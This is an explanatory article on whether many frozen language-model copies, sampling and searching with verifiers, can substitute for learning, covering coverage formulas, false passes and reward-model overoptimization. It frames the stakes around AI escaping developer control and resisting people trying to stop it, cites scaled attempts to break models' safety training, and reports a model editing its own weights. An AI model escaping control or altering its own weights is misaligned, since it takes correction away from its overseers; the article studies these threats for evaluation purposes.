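# Can many frozen AI copies, sampling and searching, do what learning would do?

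## What do learning, sampling and search mean for a model with fixed weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It runs on a neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. In training, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the text better. Further training steers the model towards useful and acceptable behaviour. The developer then deploys the model, which means releasing it to users, and in most products the weights do not change after that. A model with fixed weights is called a frozen model, and any change that further training makes to the weights is called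 a weight update.

A person gains skills over a year in a new job, but a frozen model starts its thousandth task with exactly the weights it had for its first. Some people think this limits how dangerous such models can be. Others reply that thousands of copies of the model can run at once and try thousands of variations on a solution, and a test can pick out whatever works. This kind of search might substitute for learning, though how far it can do so varies from task to task.

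### What a frozen model carries forward

*Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, gives two reasons why developers freeze their models. New training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if a model updated its weights on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily corrupt it. So a chatbot's weights don't change when a user tells it that it did well or badly.

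New information reaches a frozen model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about 2 million tokens, which Transformer estimates at 25 novels. If a user corrects a model halfway through a conversation, its later answers may improve because the correction is now part of that text. A new conversation starts with an empty window. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and paste the relevant ones back in. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that models may use the information in long contexts unreliably, with results that depend strongly on where it appears.

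Two copies of one model have identical weights but can answer the same prompt differently. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If one copy draws "sort" where the other draws "take", all the later probabilities shift, and a few hundred tokens later the two may have written quite different programs. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes the standard picture as one in which copies of a released model share one distribution of outputs for a given input, across users and over time. Whoever runs the model can turn the randomness down until the software always takes the most likely token, but then the copies answer almost alike and there is little point in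 running many of them.

### One function, many attempts

Suppose a programmer needs a short function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. She writes four tests, which use a sorted list of odd length, an unsorted list, a list of even length, and an empty list, for which the function should return nothing instead of crashing.

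She sends the same request to ten copies of a model, and each independent attempt is a sample. One sample doesn't sort the numbers and passes only the first test. Another handles the three ordinary lists correctly but crashes on the empty one, so it scores three out of four. The tests are her verifier, which is any procedure for scoring or accepting a candidate solution. Other verifiers include proof checkers, crash detectors, and a second model acting as judge. If she keeps only the highest-scoring sample, she has used best-of-n, with n = 10. Researchers who draw n samples for each task in a collection report coverage, also written pass@n, which is the share of tasks on which at least one sample is correct.

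A verifier can be wrong. One candidate might compute every median correctly but also reorder the caller's list, which another part of the program needs in its original order. None of the four tests checks for that, so the function gets full marks despite this bug. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts is called a false pass.

In best-of-n, the tenth sample doesn't benefit from the failures of the first nine. In evolutionary search, later samples build on earlier ones. The software takes the candidate that scored three out of four, puts it in the context window with its test results, and asks the model for ten variations. The verifier tests these and selects the best, and the cycle repeats. In the second round, one variation might add a line to handle the empty list and pass all four tests. These systems usually keep an archive of earlier candidates, their scores and any notes on them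 ("crashes on an empty list"), which the software uses to build prompts for later rounds.

A month later the programmer needs a similar function, and the model's weights have not changed. If she has deleted the archive, the model starts from the same point as before, and most of its samples may again crash on an empty list. If the software loads the archive into the prompt, the first sample may well succeed.

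### Two senses of learning

Whether anything learned in that month depends on what "learning" means. Transformer defines it narrowly, as a lasting change in the model's weights, and by that definition the programmer's model learned nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* likewise holds that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context is not continual learning, the usual name for learning that continues after release. But it grants that an agent (a model that software allows to act over many steps, often with tools) can carry written reflections from one trial to the next in an external memory.

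In the broad sense, learning is any lasting improvement of a system through its own experience, whichever part of the system changes. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of posts on the safety of such agents, counts an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context window, memory banks, tools or scaffold (the ordinary software that feeds the model prompts and acts on its answers). By that standard, the programmer's system, including its archive, did learn a little. The field's usage has been moving towards this broad sense. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from methods centred on a model's parameters towards adaptation of the whole system.

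Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the possibilities by what carries over and for how long. The last column applies their scheme to the median function.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | The median function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | Ten independent samples from one prompt |
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A second try in the same conversation, after the test results |
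| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | The archive, loaded into next month's prompt |
| Parameter-based | The system's parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions | Further training on the functions that passed |

They use "frozen" only for the top row. The more common usage, which is the one that matters for an argument about search, covers the first three rows, because the model's weights do not change in any of them.

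Their notation also shows what an archive does. They write the system's output as a draw from p(· | *z*, *x*), the probability of each possible output given an input *x* and an internal state *z*, which includes everything the system has retained, both memories and weights. Best-of-n holds *z* and *x* fixed and draws repeatedly from a single distribution. An archive changes *z*, so later draws come from a different distribution, which is probably better if the verifier is good.

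There is some evidence that a change outside the weights can improve results. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights on tasks that depended on knowledge the model lacked. An agent running on Mistral Large with no memory passed 6.4% of the time. A memory store built from experience raised that rate by 3.9 percentage points, and one built from instruction raised it by 10.6 points, to about 2.6 times the baseline. The agent still failed about five times in six, and the advantage disappeared on the strictest measure, which requires success in all four trials of a task.

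Whether a change is stored in the weights or in text also matters in practice. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequential tasks. Methods that only rewrote the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on future tasks. Those that used distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a better-informed one, built up knowledge more steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Stored text is easier to correct than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

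Much of the dispute over frozen models arises because people use "learning" in these two different senses. Two people may be describing the same system accurately when one says that the models cannot learn on the job and the other says that an agent built on them improves every week.

### The two positions

One side argues that AI cannot do what the worst scenarios require without learning on the job. In those scenarios, an AI system escapes its developers' control and holds out against the people trying to stop it, or produces a weapon that nobody has built before. Such work is long and unfamiliar, and its later steps require skills that can only be learned during the earlier ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed with him. The best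 evidence on this side comes from AI research. Language-model agents collectively accumulate research experience far faster than any person, as *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* notes, but nothing has yet made them as good at research from start to finish as a capable human with years of practice. According to the series, closing part of this gap probably requires weight updates, because models handle a lot of interrelated, complex information in the context window poorly.

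The other side holds that copies, compute and a test of success can replace learning. A skill makes good results likely, but someone who can produce very many results and pick out the good ones may not need it. A person who knows nothing about locks can open a three-digit combination lock by trying all thousand settings. Related views are common among people who follow the field. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models stuck at roughly their present level, with no continual learning, would still transform the world. Both views count against the assumption that a frozen model must be weak, though neither is specifically about search, and a large effect on the economy is different from the ability to carry out a catastrophe.

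Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the first side's description of the models but does not draw its conclusion about danger. He argues that language models lack real continual learning, because he thinks deep understanding has to be in the weights and no amount of context will substitute for it. But he warns readers not to infer that the models are stupid or could never scale to superintelligence.

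Both positions assume that weights stay frozen, which may not remain true. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that continual learning may prove less difficult than it seems. In October 2026 Google researchers described a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. This is published research, and Google has not announced a product, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. In a November 2026 preprint, covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model used search to change its own weights. The model, which has 27 billion weights, proposed edits to them, could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then submitted or withdrew it. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics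 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Five of the eight reported sessions ended in withdrawal, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

As long as deployed models stay frozen, the strength of the second position on a task depends on three things. First, the model has to produce a good candidate at some point. The lock's thousand settings are certain to include the right one, but a million samples from a model are not guaranteed to include a design that requires an idea far from anything in its training. Second, there has to be a way to recognise a good candidate. The lock opens at the right setting, and the median function passes its tests, but the function that scrambled the caller's list passed them too. Third, it matters how long each trial takes and how much harm a failure does. Running the four tests takes a fraction of a second, and a failure harms nothing. A laboratory experiment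 can take weeks, and a failed break-in may put the guards on alert, which makes every later attempt harder.

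## How much is gained by sampling many times?

Ten samples were plenty for the median function, because a model usually gets a function like that right or nearly right. Harder tasks need more samples, and the number depends on p, the probability that a single sample is correct.

### A single task

A sample that is correct with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, the probability that all n of them are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the coverage on that task is

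coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1%. One sample will almost certainly fail, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including a correct one, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. With 300 samples the chance is 95%. Every additional 69 samples halve the chance of failure, which is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 samples.

If each sample has probability p of success, then as a rule of thumb it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If p is one in a million, 300 samples give a 0.03% chance, 10,000 give a 1% chance, and reaching 95% takes three million. That may still be practical if the samples are programs that can be tested in a tenth of a second each, since one machine could check all three million in about three and a half days. If each check took a week in a laboratory, a search of that size would be infeasible.

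If p is zero, coverage stays at zero for every n. A model that draws its tokens at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write almost anything. In practice, "zero" means too small to expect a success in any feasible number of samples, and it is hard to tell which tasks are like that. Ten thousand failures in a row would be expected if p were zero, but they would not be surprising if p were one in 10,000. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, looked at 140 competitive programming problems for which the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written 10,000 solutions each. It never solved 87 of them. Some of those may be out of its reach and others might be solved in the next 20,000 samples, but it is impossible to tell which from these data.

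The formula assumes that samples are independent. This holds even for copies with identical weights, because the random draws are separate, so a failure in one sample doesn't change the odds for the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on 500 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce, and the estimated correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007. The shared weights give every copy the same p, which is close to zero if the model lacks an idea that the task requires.

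### A whole benchmark

Much of the research on repeated sampling starts from an experiment by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five benchmarks: two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and SWE-bench Lite, where the model has to fix a reported bug in real software so that the project's own tests pass. For most of these they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from the same prompt, but they stopped at 250 for SWE-bench Lite because each attempt is a long session with many steps.

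| Benchmark | Model | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, eight sizes | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt, 13 points less than a weaker model solved with 250 attempts. Sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the benchmark for about $11, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Sampling did not help the Pythia models in the last row of the table, which never solved a CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

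In most of these experiments, coverage rose slowly and smoothly, by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in samples. This is odd, because the formula for a single task predicts a much more abrupt rise. The chance of solving a task with p = 1% rises from about 10% with 10 samples to over 99.9% with 1,000, after which more samples add almost nothing.

This happens because p varies enormously from task to task. For example, a benchmark might have five equally large groups of tasks, each ten times harder than the one before.

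| Samples | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |

Each group's score rises quickly, but at a different number of samples, so the average rises about 20 points with each tenfold increase in samples after the first.

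*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) derives in general how the unsolved share of a benchmark falls as samples are added. In the simplest case, the tasks are spread evenly over all values of p, the chance that one sample solves a task, from 0 to 1. The share still unsolved after n samples is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). So 9 samples leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. For a single task with p = 50%, ten samples are enough to reduce the chance that it is still unsolved to about 0.1%. For large n, the benchmark's decline is approximately a power law, meaning that the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of n. The decline on a single task is exponential, because each additional sample reduces the chance of failure by the same factor.

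How fast the unsolved share falls with the number of samples, n, depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If p is the chance that one sample solves a task, and the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) for some positive b, then the unsolved share falls as n^(−b) for large n. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is the only way such a power law can arise. A smaller b means more very hard tasks. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many when b is 1 and 16 times as many when b is a quarter.

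The data fit this account. On 128 MATH problems attempted by the Pythia models, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate followed a power law. Stronger evidence comes from an exception in a second data set, which recorded repeated attempts to get several models past their safety training. With one model, Llama 3 8B, the attempts succeeded on every prompt within the budget of attempts. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

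Schaeffer and colleagues offer a method for forecasting coverage at a much larger n from a few samples per task, and it did well on synthetic data. Singh and Singh object that such forecasts depend on an assumption about the hardest tasks that the samples cannot confirm. After 16 samples, a task with a success rate of one in 10,000 per sample looks just like one with a rate of one in a billion, since both will almost certainly show 16 failures. Singh and Singh used data from Brown and colleagues to calculate what 16 samples per task could establish about failure after 1,000. Depending on the model and benchmark, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the missing information is how each task turns out after more than 16 samples. A safety evaluator who gives a model 16 attempts at each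 dangerous task may therefore learn very little about what somebody with 1,000 attempts would achieve.

### Lucky guesses

Coverage on a mathematics benchmark counts a problem as solved if any sample ends in the right answer, however the model got there. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a thousand attempts could include the right one by luck. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this by ignoring the question and guessing the most common answers in the benchmark's training set, in order of frequency. A thousand guesses per problem solved 73% of the problems.

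Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with a thousand samples, clearly better than blind guessing. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 blind guesses reached 91%, so the first ten samples account for three quarters of its lead over guessing. The Pythia models all did worse than the blind guesses, so the 57% in the first table may largely reflect luck. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. Brown and colleagues did a similar check on 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, and found that over 90% of the reasoning was sound. Luck seems to explain much of the coverage of weak models, but much less of the coverage of stronger ones.

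The objection about lucky guesses is weaker for programs and proofs, because there is no short list of common programs that might happen to repair a fault, so it hardly affects the SWE-bench Lite result. Luck is also not a flaw in brute-force search itself, since a lucky guess opens a combination lock as well as any other correct guess. The problem with MATH is that the researchers used an answer key to recognise the lucky guesses, and unsolved problems have no answer key.

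### What newer models gain

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their one-sample rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The formula still applies, but as the one-sample rate p rises, extra samples can add less on the same tasks.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) measured the gain for four recent models on choosing where to click in an image of a screen to follow an instruction, a task that matters for agents that operate computers. With eight random samples and a perfect way of picking the right one, accuracy was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than when the model always took the most likely token. The benefit varied a lot between models. More samples help little on items where a model is always right or always wrong, and Qwen3.5-4B produced a mixture of right and wrong points on 32.6% of the items, while MAI-UI-8B did so on only 9.2%.

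Almost none of this gain was available without a verifier. Choosing the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When extra samples found a correct point that a single attempt had missed, that point often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so choosing by agreement tends to discard it.

### When the result is a score

Many tasks have no pass mark, only better and worse results, such as a faster program or an antenna design that picks up a weaker signal. Best-of-n keeps the top-scoring sample, so the gain is how far that sample is likely to score above the average one. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this gain depends only on n and on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

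| Samples | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Suppose a model writes sorting programs that take 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 should take about 75 milliseconds and the best of 10,000 about 61, so the first hundred samples cut the time by 25 milliseconds and the next 9,900 cut it by another 14. For a large number of samples n, the best program's improvement over the average grows roughly in line with √(2 ln n), which has no upper limit but grows very slowly. Only about one sample in a billion would run in 40 milliseconds or less, six standard deviations better than average. Making the average program 14 milliseconds faster, through a better prompt or further training for example, would improve the best of 100 as much as taking a hundred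 times as many samples.

These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. Some quantities have a hard limit. For example, no amount of sampling will produce a program that runs faster than the hardware allows. Others have heavy tails, where a few candidates are far better than the rest, and large samples then help much more. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for instance, taking a hundred times as many samples makes the best score about ten times as high. The value of a large search on a graded task therefore depends on rare extremes, which a small trial run won't reveal.

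The figures also assume that the score measures what the searcher wants. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the case where the score is only a rough measure. Their tasks have right and wrong answers, but a reward model ranks the samples. This is a network trained to predict how good an answer is, and it sometimes gives a wrong answer a high score. Among n samples, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

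With few samples, the averages matter most. With many, the extremes decide, and these depend on how widely each group's scores spread. Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns. Accuracy can rise throughout or fall throughout, and it can also fall at first and then recover, or rise at first and then decline. The last of these occurs when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. For normally distributed scores, the two groups' best scores draw level at roughly

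n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of the correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the means are 1.5 points apart and the standard deviations 0.5 apart, n* is about 90. Beyond that point, additional samples are more likely to turn up an impressive wrong answer than a better right one.

They tested the theory with six reward models on the samples of Brown and colleagues, which gave 2,878 problem-model pairs. With one of the smaller reward models, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192, but on the problems where the decline set in, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. About 71% of the cases they examined had a combination of means and spreads that should eventually produce a decline. Since overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, the decline presumably starts later than that in many of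 these cases. It would not happen with a perfect verifier.

### Shared blind spots

A thousand samples from one model are less varied than a thousand attempts by different people. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, the model answered each problem 256 times, but the answers were so concentrated on a few common ones that they amounted to about 13 distinct answers on the median problem. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 4, when asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 completions. Most models used only a small number of strategies to prove a classic theorem of number theory. Many valid answers did not appear in any model's output.

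Samples can lack variety even when the correlation between attempts is near zero. Throws of a heavily loaded die are independent, but most of them are sixes. The coverage formula still holds because p already reflects the lack of variety, but very small values of p become more common. If a proof needs a strategy that the model never tries, the next thousand samples will mostly repeat strategies that have already failed. Copies also tend to fail together, so if one overlooks a certain kind of bug because of its training, the others will tend to overlook it too.

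One reply is that the prompt can change between samples. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with having the model write several answers in a single pass, and with having it write them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. Both alternatives gave more varied answers of comparable quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) trained a program to choose which of several models should answer each question, which produced more variety than always using the best single model. Asking for all the answers at once gave the most variety in that study, but quality fell as the list went on, a less encouraging result than Troshin and Fokkens found.

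Switching models gives only limited help, because different models often resemble each other too. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites research that found similar outputs across models given the same prompt, and other work that found even the most advanced models much less diverse than people. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. Models that misjudge the same answers might still write different solutions, though.

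A little variety can help a lot when p differs greatly between approaches. Suppose ten prompts suggest ten different approaches to a problem, and only one of them can work, with p = 1%. A searcher who puts 3,000 samples into one of the other nine gets nothing. If she divides them equally, 300 go to the approach that works, and she has a 95% chance of success. Nine tenths of her samples are wasted, but she doesn't need to know in advance which approach is right. Dividing the samples helps only if the right approach is among the ten. The studies of prompts and model choice measured how varied the answers were, but did not test whether the extra variety solves problems that a single prompt never would.

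## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

After sampling produces a correct answer, a verifier has to pick it out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the probability that at least one sample is correct, multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects a correct one if there is one. The second probability can be much smaller than the first. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer on 98% of 128 MATH problems. Choosing the model's most frequent answer, which requires no answer key, was correct on only about 43% of the problems, and more samples hardly changed that.

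### A pass/fail test

Suppose that 1% of a model's samples are correct, and that a test passes all of these but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The test gives no way to tell these 298 samples apart, so one chosen at random has a 34% chance of being correct. With 100,000 samples, 2,980 would pass, and the chance would still be 34%.

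In general, let p be the share of samples that are correct, t the share of correct samples that pass, and f the share of wrong samples that pass. Then a fraction tp of all samples are correct and pass, and a fraction f(1 − p) are wrong and pass, so

share of passing samples that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This formula does not depend on n, the number of samples. Drawing more samples only raises the chance that at least one passes, which is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that a single sample passes. Multiplying 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ by the earlier formula gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer.

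| Samples | At least one is correct | At least one passes | The chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 34% |

With ten samples, the flawed test does nearly as well as a perfect one because wrong answers have few chances to pass. With a thousand samples, it loses two thirds of the coverage.

The same test does much worse on harder tasks. The next table shows what it would pass out of a million samples.

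| Share of samples that are correct | Correct samples that pass | Wrong samples that pass | Share of passing samples that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 18,000 | 85% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

Correct samples become ten times rarer from one row to the next, but the number of false passes barely changes because nearly all the samples are wrong. For a passing sample to be 95% likely to be correct, the false-pass rate must be about p/19 or lower. That is 1 in 1,900 if p is 1%, and 1 in 19 million if p is one in a million. Checking three million samples may be practical when each check takes a tenth of a second, but a search of that size is only useful with an almost perfect test. A combination lock provides one, since no wrong setting opens it. So does a proof checker, and a crash detector can come close.

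Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a test never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the searcher needs twice as many samples but can still trust whatever passes.

### What unit tests let through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the few tests that originally came with each task as the verifier, and a much larger set that other researchers wrote later as the truth. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

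One typical false pass was a function that was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the error didn't show up. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempt, the weak model cannot catch up, however many programs it samples. This was true of several of the models when compared with GPT-4o. The result also qualifies Brown and colleagues' finding that many attempts by a weaker model can beat one attempt by a stronger one. In their SWE-bench Lite experiment, the same tests were used to select repairs and to measure success, so a false pass would have counted as a solved task.

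Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a false pass does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of up to eight points for a false pass. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free. With high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero. At a penalty of four, submitting a program raises the expected score only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being right. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so a program that passes only on the fiftieth attempt usually belongs to a hard task, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong.

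These numbers come from short programs with human-written tests, and tasks with especially poor tests account for much of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why, for some model families, the best number of attempts was far higher when the penalty was low. The right penalty also depends on the searcher. A company that ships a faulty security library may suffer for years. Someone who can discard a candidate that turns out not to work and try the next one has a penalty close to zero, so more samples never make the result worse.

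### Better models make subtler errors

Iyengar found that one part of this problem gets worse as models improve. He reanalysed the HumanEval programs of 17 models and calculated what share of each model's wrong programs passed the original tests. The share rose almost in step with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, whereas a strong model's handle the ordinary cases and fail on an unusual one.

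This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the false-pass rates above, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

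That advantage disappears on tasks that are hard for both models. If each model is right 1% of the time and the false-pass rates stay the same, 40% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with only 3% of the strong model's. These rates are averages over easy tasks and may not hold for hard ones. Still, large searches are mostly used for tasks on which even the best model rarely succeeds, and a test suite strict enough for last year's model may be too lenient for its successor.

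If a verifier gives a score rather than a plain pass or fail, a partial remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each model whose answers it checks. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model on mathematics problems. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of 19 reward models. When he reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give.

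### Choosing the highest score

When the verifier gives a score, the top-scoring candidate is likely to be both good and overrated. Write the score as true quality plus error. If the two are independent and each follows a bell curve, a candidate whose score is some distance above average is, on average, truly better by only a fraction of that distance:

real share of the apparent gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

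If quality and the verifier's error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. For example, if each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the highest-scoring of 100 samples should score about 35 points above average. About 18 of those points are quality and the rest are verifier error. A perfect verifier would find a sample about 25 points better than average. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, only a tenth of the apparent gain is real.

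Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it is too optimistic. It implies that picking a higher score always improves true quality at least a little, but in their experiments true quality eventually fell.

Since human ratings are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) stand in for human opinion and called its scores the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. To express how hard best-of-n selects, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true gain followed

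R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain rises, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline is slow when counted in samples, because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gain would not disappear completely until about 5 million.

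Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak in true quality. Updating the answering model's weights against the same scores also made true quality rise and then fall, though both the rise and the fall took a larger KL divergence than with best-of-n. Switching from search to training therefore doesn't avoid the problems caused by a flawed score.

A decline requires errors that the simple formula leaves out. Extreme errors might be more common than in a bell curve, for instance because scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones. Or the score might stop tracking quality among unusual answers. For example, a reward model that has learned to score detailed answers higher might keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves the answer.

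Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with ln M fits almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse.

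They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

K is the KL divergence, which is close to ln n − 1 when the number of samples, n, is large, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. More samples can help only while K is the smaller term. After that, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. A verifier trained on a few thousand examples can therefore guide only a modest search, however many copies of the model are available.

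Other research since 2022 has looked for ways to reduce the damage. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that a rise and fall also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They also cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

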